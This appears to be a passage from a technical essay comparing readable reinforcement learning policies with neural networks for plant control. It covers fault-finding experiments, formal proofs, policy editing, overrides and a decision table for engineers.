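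In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found an error of this kind. Some of their simulated search-and-rescue robots explored every room before clearing any rubble. They asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to explain a robot's behaviour when its current move fitted both this strategy and another. When GPT-4 was given a record of what the robot had done, it failed to identify the exploring strategy in all 20 attempts, because it assumed that the robot was trying to rescue people as soon as possible. When it was instead given the relevant path through a decision tree copied from the robot's policy, it succeeded in 18 of 20.

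Explanations of this second kind also helped people. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 university students to predict a robot's next move. When the students saw an explanation that a language model had written from the tree path, their odds of predicting correctly were about four times as high as with no explanation and 18 times as high as with a plain list of the rules on the path. The rules alone therefore don't seem to have helped, even though researchers usually call them the interpretable part. This is probably because the rules show why the robot made its current move, but predicting the next one requires knowing its goal.

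However, the participants could not tell which explanations contained invented facts. Some also liked explanations that did not match the robot's strategy, because the explanations could have been true of a different robot. Newer language models would presumably invent less, but an engineer who relies on a model's summary of a readable policy is again relying on a post-hoc explanation. With a readable policy, unlike an opaque one, the engineer can check any sentence of the summary against the policy itself.

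If engineers will read policies with the help of a language model, it makes sense to test the engineer and the model together. A score from a language model alone is still a proxy, so the condition that Doshi-Velez and Kim set for proxies applies to it, just as it does to a leaf count.

### A test for readable controllers

None of these experiments had plant engineers judge a controller for a plant they know. Such an experiment need not be large, and its design can draw on the results so far.

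The engineers' task should be to find faults. The experimenters take several working controllers and plant a fault in about half of them, such as a reversed sign, a denominator that can reach zero, or a missing response to one of the inputs. The faults should include both strange actions and missing considerations, since reading probably reveals strange actions more easily. Each engineer gets as much time as the job would allow and decides whether to approve each controller. An engineer who rejects one also has to name a state in which it would go wrong, and the experimenters run the controller from that state to check. This would expose lucky rejections like those Hurley and colleagues observed.

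The comparison group should judge the same faults in an opaque controller, with the same test results and recordings of the controller at work. The recordings are needed because people can learn a lot by watching. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a study in which participants watch demonstrations of a robot and then predict what it will do in new surroundings. If engineers who have only watched a controller find as many faults as those who have read it, the readable form has added nothing. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations written by a person. A control engineer could write a page about each controller, which would show how much the readable form could be improved.

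Experimenters should count how often engineers approve faulty controllers, because overall accuracy can hide this error. If nine out of ten controllers are sound, an engineer who approves everything is right 90% of the time and catches no faults. They should report wrongly rejected controllers separately, since an engineer could avoid approving any faulty controller by rejecting everything. They should also record how confident the engineers were in each wrong approval, because a confident approval is less likely to lead to further checks.

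Suppose engineers approve 50% of faulty controllers when the controllers are opaque and 30% when they are readable. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs about 90 judgements of faulty controllers in each group. Fifteen engineers who each judge six faulty controllers would provide enough for one group, although a few more engineers would be wise because judgements by the same person tend to be similar.

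The same data could validate a proxy. If the controllers vary in size, the experimenters can check whether engineers miss more faults as the number of leaves grows, or as the time and size scores of Kohler and colleagues rise. A proxy that predicts the missed faults could be used to compare other controllers of the same form, for readers with similar training. The results might also show the size beyond which engineers stop finding faults, which would give researchers a better reason for their size limits than they have now.

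## Reading, proving and repairing the policy

Nobody has yet measured how many faults plant engineers find by reading a controller, but researchers have published policies that a reader can check for faults. One is the equation with the troublesome division that Hein and colleagues learned for their hardware cart.

### A term that can grow without limit

The term in question is

−(angle 9 steps ago) / (0.65 + angular speed 8 steps ago)

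Suppose the pole leaned 1 unit to the right nine steps ago. The term then adds the following to the push:

| Angular speed 8 steps ago | Denominator | Added to the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | −1.5 |
| −0.60 | 0.05 | −20 |
| −0.64 | 0.01 | −100 |
| −0.66 | −0.01 | +100 |
| −0.70 | −0.05 | +20 |

A current lean of 1 unit adds only 25 elsewhere in the equation, so the division outweighs everything else when the speed is near −0.65. The division's effect also reverses direction as the speed passes −0.65. Hein and colleagues print the equation without discussing this.

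Anyone who knows school algebra can find the problem in seconds, but random tests could easily miss it. A policy that balances well keeps the pole almost still, so the pole may never turn that fast unless something knocks it. Even then, the speed might be close to −0.65 for only one step, and a single wrong push rarely drops the pole.

Reading the equation doesn't show whether the pole ever turns at that speed. An engineer would therefore have more to do:

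1. Find out the units. In the model for this cart, the angular speed is the change in angle from one step to the next. If the angle is in radians, −0.65 means 37 degrees in a single step, which would not happen while the pole is balancing. If it is in degrees, −0.65 is an ordinary speed that a light knock could cause. The 17,000 recorded transitions would show which speeds occurred, although a person drove the cart for those and the learned policy may reach others.
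2. Check the limits of the motor and the software. No motor can push infinitely hard, so the cart would get a full push one way and perhaps a full push the other way a step later. If the denominator is exactly zero, the program might stop with an error, which could be worse.
3. Add a guard. While the pole is still, the term is only about 1.5 times the old angle, compared with 25 times the present one. The engineer could fix the denominator at 0.65, or delete the term, and see whether the return on the learned model drops.

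The readable form made this fault easy to find but also allowed it to happen. A neural network that limits its output to a fixed range could not produce an infinite push.

### How a proof can cover every state

Algebra worked here because the equation is short. A computer can do something similar on a larger scale for a decision tree, because the tree divides the states into a finite number of regions and takes one action in each.

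An invented thermostat shows the idea. If the temperature is 20°C or less, the heater runs and the room warms by 1 degree per step. Otherwise the heater is off and the room cools by half a degree. We want to prove that a room that starts between 18 and 22°C stays in that range:

- From 18 to 20°C, the heater runs, so the next temperature is between 19 and 21°C.
- Above 20 and up to 22°C, the heater is off, so the next temperature is between 19.5 and 21.5°C.

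Both results lie between 18 and 22°C, so the same argument applies to every later step. The two calculations therefore cover infinitely many temperatures over an unlimited time.

Bastani and colleagues did this for a toy version of *Pong*. A ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the controller moves a paddle along the bottom to keep the ball in play. Five numbers describe the state: the ball's position and velocity, with two numbers each, and the paddle's position. Their proof works like this:

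1. Divide the states into regions where a single linear formula gives the next state. The tree's thresholds supply some of the boundaries and the walls supply the others.
2. For each time step, write down the constraint that if the state is in a certain region, the next state follows from that region's formula.
3. Add the constraint that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and does not get back there within 40 steps. The ball moves up or down by at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for a ball that the paddle returns.
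4. Give all the constraints to a solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying all of them at once. Bastani and colleagues used one called Z3.

If the solver finds such numbers, they describe an actual game that the controller loses. If it proves that none exist, the ball always returns to the upper half, where the same argument applies again, so the controller never loses.

### A perfect score and a losing game

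The tree had 31 nodes and averaged 250 steps, the maximum, over 50 test games. By the 3 / p formula, 50 games without a loss rule out only failure rates above about 6%. But the solver found a losing case. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

Bastani and colleagues then found two repairs by studying this case. The tree was taking a clearly poor action in one part of the state space, so they added a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also worked, without changing the tree. For each repair, they ran the solver again and proved that the controller never loses. Every check took less than five seconds.

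The solver found this fault, and nobody reports having noticed it by reading the tree's 31 nodes. Being able to read the tree helped afterwards, in working out what was wrong and where to put the extra question. The neural network that the tree copied did not lose from the same starting position, but Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot know whether it loses from others.

### Proofs for trees and for networks

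The paper also compares the speed of proofs for trees and networks on a different property, robustness. A policy is robust in a given state if small errors in the inputs do not change its action. For five states of the original Atari *Pong*, Bastani and colleagues calculated how large the errors could get before the action changed. The calculation took just under 2.9 seconds per state for a tree with 769 nodes. For a network, using Reluplex, then a leading tool for checking neural networks, it took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds in four of the states and gave no answer after an hour in the fifth. A larger tree, with 7,967 nodes and the same score as the smaller one, took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

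A robust policy does not necessarily play well. For example, a policy that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust but loses every game. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the Atari tree wins, because they had no equations for how the game behaves.

The timings also date from 2018, and tools for verifying networks have improved since. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes checks on single decisions as the most mature kind, with several tools that engineers can apply directly to trained networks. Its example is a robot that must never choose to go forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. Proofs about what happens over many steps remain hard, and an engineer needs such a proof to show that a pole stays up.

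### Longer proofs for cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree with three nodes keeps the pole up for ten steps in a version of cart-pole where the cart has to keep moving right. The proof took 1.5 seconds and uses a linear approximation of the system. In Gymnasium's cart-pole, the pole stays up for about ten steps even if the controller always pushes the same way, so a ten-step proof rules out few bad controllers.

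In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extended such proofs to much longer periods. Their program starts with a box that contains every possible starting state, cuts it along the tree's thresholds, and calculates where each piece will be one step later. It repeats this with the new pieces, checking after every step whether any piece has left the safe region. The calculated pieces are slightly too large, so a proof of safety is reliable, but a reported failure may be a false alarm.

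König and colleagues applied this to six tree policies for Gymnasium's cart-pole, three copied from networks with VIPER and three trained by gradients. All six had an average return of at least 490 out of 500, and all six passed the check for ten steps. The program could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and for one it got no further than step 27. This doesn't mean that all six are unsafe, because in some cases the program ran out of memory. But they did find episodes in which two of the trees fail before step 200.

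One of those two failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. An engineer would need to run about 25 million random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The directed searches described earlier might find one faster, but if they didn't, that would not prove that no failures exist.

None of these proofs requires a person to understand the tree, so a plant owner who only wants the proof can accept a larger tree than an owner who wants engineers to read it.

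### A *Pong* player that watched its opponent

A proof can only check a property that somebody has already thought of. The argument for readable policies also relies on people noticing faults that nobody had listed. The best example is in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024).

One method for Atari games gives the learner named objects instead of pixels. In *Pong*, these include the ball, the player's paddle and the opponent's paddle. The method calculates relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them, and trains a small network on these quantities. It then copies the network into a decision tree with VIPER. A person can follow the path through the tree for any moment in a game and see which quantities led to the action.

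When Delfosse and colleagues followed such a path in *Pong*, they saw that the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so the paddle's height and the ball's height have a correlation above 99%. A player that copies the opponent's height is therefore usually in the right place.

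More tests on the ordinary game would not have revealed this, since the opponent always follows the ball. So Delfosse and colleagues tried two altered versions, one where the opponent plays as usual but is invisible and another where it stops moving after it returns the ball. With the opponent invisible, both the tree and neural networks trained on the ordinary game played about as badly as a random policy.

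Post-hoc explanations of the networks had not revealed the problem. Heat maps marked the ball and both paddles as important, which seems sensible for table tennis, but they did not show how the networks used each object.

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the fault by removing the opponent from the inputs and retraining. The new policy could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible opponent.

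This is good evidence that reading a policy can reveal a fault nobody was looking for. The ball's absence from the tree might have been easy to overlook, but what the tree used instead was odd enough to stand out. Reading the tree also led directly to a test that confirmed the suspicion and then exposed the same weakness in networks that nobody could read.

It is still a single case, and the method's designers reported it themselves. We don't know how many faults they missed when reading the policy. They also took the objects' positions from the game's memory, so the policy did not have to find the ball in an image.

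### Changing a line of the policy

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the same fault without retraining. They copied a network into a tree and wrote the tree out as a short Python program made of "if" and "else" lines. Their *Pong* program had six conditions, one of which used the height of the opponent's paddle, and they changed that condition to use the height of the ball instead. The edited program played the ordinary game as well as before and no longer got worse when the opponent stopped moving.

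Their second example is *Seaquest*, in which a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers. According to the manual, the aim is to retrieve as many divers as possible, but the learner gets its points for killing enemies, so it rarely brings divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues took a program with 32 nodes and added one line at the start that sends the submarine up once it has a diver. The submarine then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. But the new line overrides everything below it, including any rules for avoiding enemies, so an engineer would want to check what else had changed.

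The *Pong* edit depends more on readability than the *Seaquest* edit does. Anyone could put the *Seaquest* line in front of a neural network, as long as the program can detect when the submarine has a diver. The *Pong* edit changes a condition inside the policy, so someone first had to find that condition and understand what it did.

Editing a policy is safe only if its conditions mean what they seem to mean. Kohler and colleagues also copied an expert's rule for fertilising maize, which gives fixed amounts about 40, 45 and 80 days after planting. The copy chose exactly the same amounts, but one of its conditions subtracts the number of days since planting from an amount of nitrogen and checks whether the result is below −17.5. An agronomist confirmed that the inputs make sense, but a farmer who wanted to move the second dose back by a week would have trouble finding the number to change.

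*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) points out that the policy may need to be repaired several steps before the observed violation. For example, if no push can save a pole that is already falling, changing the leaf that was active at that moment would achieve nothing.

König and colleagues deal with this by tracing each failure back in time, by ten steps for cart-pole, and starting half of the new training episodes from that point. This raised the average length of the safety proof from 64 steps to at least 93. The same amount of extra training from ordinary starting states raised it to at least 85, so much of the gain came from training for longer. The average return also fell from 496 to 423. The method did better on a version of mountain car, where none of the 12 original policies provably reached the goal from every starting position, but 53 of 60 retrained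 ones did, compared with 46 of 60 after ordinary training.

### A bridge policy with one question

Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, trained a policy for looking after steel bridge girders. Inspectors record what share of the girders is in each of four conditions, from best to worst. Each year the policy chooses between doing nothing, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation and replacement, and the aim is to keep the total cost low, including the risk of collapse. Training started with a smooth tree of 9,216 adjustable numbers. After pruning, only one question was left:

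repair if 5.72 × (share in best condition) − 0.663 × (share in second-best condition) ≤ 3.88, otherwise do maintenance

In 1,000 simulated cases, this rule cost an average of 1,594 units per girder element, about 3% more than a neural network at 1,541.

The rule can be simplified further, to roughly "repair unless at least 70% of the girders are in the best condition". If no girders are in the second-best condition, the policy switches to maintenance when 68% are in the best one. If all the others are in the second-best condition, it switches at 71%. Moayyedi and Yang give a looser summary, that maintenance may be enough when the best condition is more common than the second-best. With 50% in the best condition and 20% in the second-best, however, the formula gives 2.73, and the policy chooses repair.

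The rule also shows that the policy never leaves a bridge alone for a year, so an agency would need enough crews to visit every bridge annually. The policy never rehabilitates or replaces anything either, even if every girder is in the worst condition.

An agency might not be allowed to accept that. Moayyedi and Yang consider a hypothetical agency that must rehabilitate a bridge once more than 10% of its girders are in the worst condition. They put this requirement above the learned question and ran the policy with and without it on 1,000 new cases. The average cost was 1,561 with the requirement and 1,591 without it. Costs varied so much between cases that the difference could be due to chance, but the requirement didn't seem to make the policy more expensive.

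The agency could put the same requirement in front of a neural network, as with the *Seaquest* line. But the readable rule also lets its engineers see what happens just below the limit. A bridge with 9% of its girders in the worst condition gets repair or maintenance and never rehabilitation, and the engineers can discuss whether that is acceptable.

### What reading and proof leave open

A policy's text gives the action in each state, but not what happens as the policy and the system affect each other over hours. For example, if the thermostat's sensor reports the temperature three steps late, the heater runs for four more steps after the room reaches 20°C, because the late readings are still at or below 20°C. The room then reaches 24°C. The rule is unchanged and looks just as sensible, but it no longer keeps the room below 22°C.

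Marzari and colleagues make the same point about proofs of single decisions. A policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe, because small errors add up over time. A proof that rules this out has to include a description of the system, and that description may be wrong.

The earlier proof about the thermostat is correct, but only for a room whose sensor responds instantly. Bastani and colleagues' proof for toy *Pong* likewise assumes that the ball never loses speed. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume the system's dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while real systems are subject to disturbances and change over time.

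This is a serious obstacle for a plant that has only records. Its engineers would have to use a learned model as the description, which in the Siemens work is a neural network. A proof about the whole loop would then have to cover that network, even if the policy is short, and any errors in the model would carry over to the proof. Properties of the policy alone can be checked without knowing how the plant responds. For example, an engineer can go through the leaves of a tree and confirm that none of them opens a fuel valve when the pressure is above its limit.

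A proof also covers only the property that someone specified. Bastani and colleagues had a cart-pole tree that earned a perfect return of 200 and passed all their other checks, but when they tried to prove it was stable, they found it wasn't. A stable tree makes the pole and cart settle at the balance point, whereas the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. They then trained another tree with a different teacher and proved in 3.9 seconds that it makes the pole and cart settle if all four state variables start within 0.03 of the balance point.

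The specification is therefore incomplete in the same way the tests were. If nobody has thought of wear, no property will cover it, and a controller that ruins the valves can still be proved to keep the plant within its temperature limits. People must still judge whether a formally written property is the right one, and those in the capture-the-flag experiments usually accepted specifications that allowed their side to lose.

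## Deciding between a readable policy and a neural network

An engineer who has trained both a readable policy and a neural network for the same plant can use only one of them to control it. If the network performs better, the engineer can measure how much return the plant would lose under the readable policy. The benefit of readability is harder to measure, because other safeguards also reduce the risk of running a policy that nobody can fully test.

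### The price in lost return

Ringer and Tokic took trained networks for ten practice tasks and copied each one into a decision tree with at most 1,024 leaves. These are seven of the comparisons, with average returns (higher is better):

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming robot (*Swimmer*) | 355 | 355 |
| Mountain car | −101 | −102 |
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Moon lander, continuous thrust | 262 | 236 |
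| Moon lander, on-off thrust | 149 | 233 |
| Walking robot (*Walker2d*) | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Running robot (*HalfCheetah*) | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The trees lost about half the return on the walking and running robots, which have six joints each to control, and none on the swimming robot, which has two. Each leaf specifies one fixed combination of forces, so a tree probably needs far more leaves to vary six forces smoothly than two.

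The 2% loss on cart-pole may be more serious than it looks, because the tree sometimes failed, while the network kept the pole up for all 500 steps in every test episode. A plant owner might accept using 2% more fuel but not an occasional breakdown.

On the lander with on-off thrust, the tree did much better than the network it copied. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the network had overfitted. The network may also have chosen some of its actions at random, as policies trained by its algorithm can, while a tree always takes the same action in the same state.

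Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their most successful method removes the branches that the policy visits least, re-runs the policy, and accepts the cut only if the average return is at least

min( max(R − d, F), B − d )

Each cut to the tree must leave a return of at least min(B, R) − d, and never less than a floor F, where B is the return of the original tree, R is the return before this cut, and d is the loss allowed per cut. Suppose that B is 236, d is 12 and F is 165. The first cut must leave a return of at least 224. If it leaves 226, the next cut must leave at least 214, so small losses can add up until the return reaches the floor. If a cut raises the return to 260, the next one still has to leave only 224. The outline of the algorithm in the paper's appendix instead uses the lower of R − d and F as the minimum, so the return can fall below the floor.

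On the lander with continuous thrust, the average return fell to 137 when the tree was pruned to 121 leaves, then recovered to 206 at 32 leaves. Pruning only removes branches, so either some of the removed branches were harmful or the recovery was partly luck. Individual returns varied by about 150 around the average for the 126-leaf tree and by 91 for the 32-leaf tree. The 43-point difference between their averages would be about one standard error if each average came from 20 episodes, and about 2.5 standard errors if each came from 100.

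The method also keeps the trees that score well in a noisy test, which makes them look better than they are. An engineer should test the final tree again on new episodes before comparing it with the network.

### Whether readability has to cost anything

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without evidence. They accept that extremely small models almost always lose accuracy, but a readable model doesn't have to be that small. One of their examples is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to predict whether someone will commit another crime. It can require more than 130 inputs, yet it doesn't seem more accurate than a small decision tree that uses only a couple.

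They attribute this to the large number of different models that reach nearly the same accuracy on many problems. The more such models there are, the more likely one of them is readable. As a quick test, they suggest running several very different learning algorithms. If all of them do about equally well, a readable model is worth searching for. Cart-pole passes this test, since the equations, fuzzy rules and swarm-trained network that Hein and colleagues compared had penalties between 2.69 and 2.83, but the running robot looks less promising.

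A weak search can also make the loss in performance from using a readable policy look larger than it is. Rudin and colleagues show a classification problem where a standard algorithm, which adds one question at a time, built a tree with 16 leaves that was right in 69% of new cases. A method that searches for the best tree overall found one with nine leaves that was right in 73%. *SPOT* warns that algorithms that add one question at a time can do arbitrarily badly on some problems. Ringer and Tokic used such an algorithm, so part of the loss on the robots may be due to the search.

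Most of this evidence comes from classification. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues knew of no general method for reinforcement learning with neural networks that was interpretable and performed well. One of the open questions they listed was when a readable policy can perform as well as an opaque one.

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, answer this question for one kind of problem. A learner has to reach a goal by the shortest route around a number of box-shaped obstacles. For a flat maze, they build a perfect decision tree as follows:

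1. Extend every edge of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, each of which is either completely free or completely blocked.
2. Calculate the shortest distance to the goal from every point where two lines cross. Mansour and colleagues prove that some shortest route always leaves a rectangle at one of its corners.
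3. Let the tree find the learner's rectangle by halving the remaining possibilities with each question.
4. Let it compare the routes through the four corners and choose the shortest.

With 10 obstacles, there are 22 columns and 22 rows. The tree needs five questions to find the column, five to find the row and three to compare the corners, or 13 in total. With 100 obstacles, it needs only about 19. In general, the number of questions grows in proportion to log k + 2^d, where k is the number of obstacles and d the number of dimensions.

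This makes single decisions easy to trace, but the whole tree can be very large. Ten obstacles produce 484 rectangles and a hundred produce about 40,800, and each free rectangle needs its own leaves. The term 2^d also grows quickly with the number of state variables, so a region has four corners in a two-dimensional maze but 131,072 when the state has 17 variables.

The proof also assumes a known map and a learner that either moves as intended or stays put, so it doesn't cover the frozen lake, where the learner can slip sideways.

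### Tasks with no readable competitor

Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks currently do better on raw data such as images and sound, where a single pixel, for example, means nothing by itself. Mansour and colleagues say that for Go, chess and Atari games, people have found good policies that are opaque but none that are readable, though they add that readable ones may exist.

Policies that control robots from camera images are even further from any readable class. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) studies three policies that move a robot arm based on an image and a written instruction. One, OpenVLA, has about 7 billion fitted numbers. Such policies learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, but whoever approves them has the same problem as with reinforcement learning. They do very well on standard tests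 but can fail badly when someone moves the camera or changes the arm's starting position.

For a task like this, the engineer has no readable policy to compare with the network. The engineer can either run the network with other safeguards or not automate the task, so it matters how much each safeguard can reveal about untested situations.

### Explaining the network afterwards

Shapley values are a common kind of post-hoc explanation. They divide a policy's output in one state among its inputs, based on how much the output changes on average when each input becomes known. In the example state from earlier, the four-term cart-pole equation gives a push of −0.214. If the inputs vary independently and average zero, the Shapley values are simply the four terms of the equation:

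- pole angle: 0.698
- angular speed: −0.6
- cart position: −0.5
- cart speed: 0.188

An engineer who knows that the policy is a linear equation without a constant can divide each of the four values by its input to get the weights, then use them to calculate the push in any other state. If the policy is a neural network, the values apply only to this state.

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, also object that such explanations don't let people predict or reproduce what a policy does. They therefore used Shapley values from many states to derive a linear rule from each of three cart-pole networks. In every rule, all four inputs have weights of the same sign, as in the Siemens equation, and they report that the rules performed competitively with the networks. But if a rule performs that well, the engineer can run it instead of the network.

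A simpler model that cannot replace the network must act differently from it in some states. The tree for the running robot, for example, earned little more than half the network's return. Someone who used this tree to explain the network would be wrong about the network's actions in some states and would not know which ones.

Such errors have misled people outside reinforcement learning. According to Rudin and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with another model in which race was important, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race in ways that age and criminal history did not explain. Rudin and colleagues say this conclusion doesn't follow, and that how COMPAS depends on race remains unclear.

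Post-hoc explanations can still suggest what to test. But for an untested state, an explanation is only a prediction of what the network will do, and checking it requires running the network in that state.

### Studying the network's internal workings

Researchers can also study the network directly, without fitting a simpler model to it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) does this for a reinforcement learning policy that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

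The network keeps 96 grids of numbers, called channels, whose cells correspond to the squares of the board. In 59 of them, high numbers mark squares from which a box or the player will later move in a particular direction. Together they form a plan that a person can read. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37. They could make the network choose a different move in 88% of cases by editing the movement channels. Bush, Chung and colleagues had earlier edited the plan in the same kind of network so that the player took a longer route than necessary (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

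Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of how the network plans. Certain weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. The network applies the same weights to every board, so this explanation also applies to boards that nobody has tried. The group tested it on a 40 by 40 puzzle. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved the puzzle after they strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4.

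The study also found a difference between the reward and what the network had learned. The reward deducts 0.1 for every step, but the network's plan doesn't track path length. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path connects to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Reading a small tree can reveal a wrongly learned goal with much less work, as in a case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026).

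This is probably the best evidence that people can understand an opaque policy well enough to predict its behaviour in new situations. But it took a team of specialists to explain part of one fairly small network, and they found no pattern in 21 of the 96 channels, so an engineer could not rule out a fault in those.

Less complete studies can still expose weaknesses. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used simple classifiers to find out what driving policies represent internally about where nearby cars will be in one to four seconds. Their reinforcement learning policy covered 99% of the distance to its goal on average, but before its few collisions, the other car stood out in the network's internal numbers mainly in the last second, too late to avoid a crash. When the researchers changed the internal prediction for a nearby car, the policy's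 planned route changed in 37 of 58 cases.

Ahmed and colleagues use a network's internal activity to raise an alarm while a robot works. They break the activity down into features and name those that reliably match a fact, such as the gripper being near the bowl. If the gripper closes too early, the alarm can show that the feature for closing it was active while the feature for being near the bowl was not. On one policy, the named features detected failures just as well as the full set of internal numbers did, with half as many false alarms. Unlike a test before approval, an alarm can respond to an unforeseen situation when it arises. But the robot needs a safe way to stop when the alarm goes off, and an alarm trained on past failures may miss a new kind.

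### Proving properties of the network

A proof can cover untested states even if nobody understands the network. Many networks use neurons that output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a network with two such neurons might take a single input x between −1 and 1. One neuron receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. We want to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5.

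Each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because it ignores the fact that the two neurons are never active together. A verification program can account for this by splitting the range at zero. The first neuron outputs 0 when x is negative, and the second outputs 0 when x is positive. The sum is at most 1 in both cases, so the limit holds for every x.

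Every neuron may need such a split, so 20 neurons can lead to about a million cases and 300 to more than 10⁹⁰. Good programs avoid checking most of these cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used their tool Reluplex to prove properties of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. When Bastani and colleagues compared networks and trees on *Pong*, such proofs took much longer for the networks.

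The inputs can be a bigger obstacle to verification than the number of neurons. If a policy takes five named quantities as input, an engineer can define the states in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead. Nobody can write down the set of all camera images that show the same situation. A proof for an image-based policy therefore usually covers only small changes to particular images, which leaves out most of the situations the engineer is worried about.

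### Overriding the network

An engineer can also leave the network unproved and let a simpler controller overrule it. In the thermostat example, the room warms by 1 degree per step with the heater on, cools by half a degree with it off, and must stay between 18 and 22°C. Suppose that a network decides when to heat, subject to two rules:

- Above 21°C, the heater is always off.
- Below 18.5°C, the heater is always on.

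If the room is above 21°C, it cools to between 20.5 and 21.5°C, and if it is below 18.5°C, it warms to between 19 and 19.5°C. Anywhere in between, the next temperature is between 18 and 22°C, whichever action the network takes. The room therefore stays in its range even if the network is badly trained. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it remains valid after retraining, which would suit a controller that retrains every night, like the hotel valves.

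An override gives stronger evidence than the other safeguards do that the property it protects will hold in untested states. But the proof depends on the description of the room being accurate, and a sensor that reports late would invalidate it. The override must also step in while it can still prevent the failure. For a pole on a cart, this requires knowing the states from which the pole can still be kept from falling. For a plant with 180 inputs, working out the equivalent states may be as hard as the control problem itself.

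The two rules also allow the network to switch the heater on and off at every step, which would keep the room comfortable but wear out the switch. An override protects only against harms that someone has listed, so the original reason for wanting a readable policy remains. But the override can be a small tree or equation, which gives engineers something short to read.

### Putting a readable policy on top of learned perception

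*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* treats readable inputs and readable decisions as separate parts of the problem. A hybrid policy can therefore use a neural network to turn camera images into named quantities and a small tree or equation to choose the action. For *Pong*, the network would output the positions of the ball and paddles.

Separating perception from the policy makes testing easier. People can label a photograph with the true position of the ball, so engineers can test the perception network as they would a classifier, without running whole episodes. They can read the policy separately. The test images still have to resemble the ones the controller will receive, which depend partly on its actions.

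Even a correct tree acts wrongly if the network gets the ball's position wrong. If the network makes one such error in 10,000 images and processes 40 images per second, it makes an error about every four minutes. A single error may do no harm, but unusual lighting could cause hundreds in a row. Engineers should also test how the policy behaves when its inputs are wrong for several seconds.

The quantities also need names, unlike the 16 features in the *Ms. Pac-Man* trees of Qian and colleagues.

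Engineers can also put a readable policy at the top of a hierarchy. Rudin and colleagues describe a learner that stacks a blue block by finding it, getting it and putting it down, using skills that a person has described. If a readable policy chooses among such skills, an engineer can check their order and the conditions for using each one, even though the movements remain opaque.

### A decision table

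To compare the cost of readability with its benefit, an engineer has to put both in the same units. Suppose a plant spends $10 million a year on fuel with a network, and a readable policy would burn 3% more, adding $300,000 a year. If a serious failure would cost $30 million, the readable policy breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of such a failure by one percentage point. Nobody has measured this reduction for a real plant, so the engineer has to estimate it, counting only the faults that tests, proofs and overrides would miss.

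The choices in this table are judgements based on the evidence above, not results of an experiment:

| Size of the state | Worst failure | Specification | Time to read | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Cheap and reversible | Any | Any | The policy with the best return, with monitoring |
| A few named quantities | Serious | Has known gaps | Hours or days | A readable policy, even if it costs some return |
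| A few named quantities | Serious | Nearly complete | Minutes | A network or large tree, with proofs and an override |
| Hundreds of named quantities | Serious | Has known gaps | Hours or days | A short policy that uses only a few of them; if the search finds none, a network with an override and a gradual introduction |
| Camera images | Serious | Has known gaps | Hours or days | A readable policy on top of tested perception, with an override |
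| Hundreds of quantities or images | Serious | Has known gaps | Minutes | A network that only recommends actions, with a person deciding |

Rudin and colleagues likewise say that interpretable models are probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions and for decisions that people can check and correct afterwards. The option in the last row works only if the person has time to judge each recommendation, so it can't be used with controllers that act many times a second. Tasks that need such controllers may have to wait.

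The bridge policy with a single question belongs in the second row. It costs 3% more, which seems a small increase in exchange for a rule that engineers can discuss and amend.

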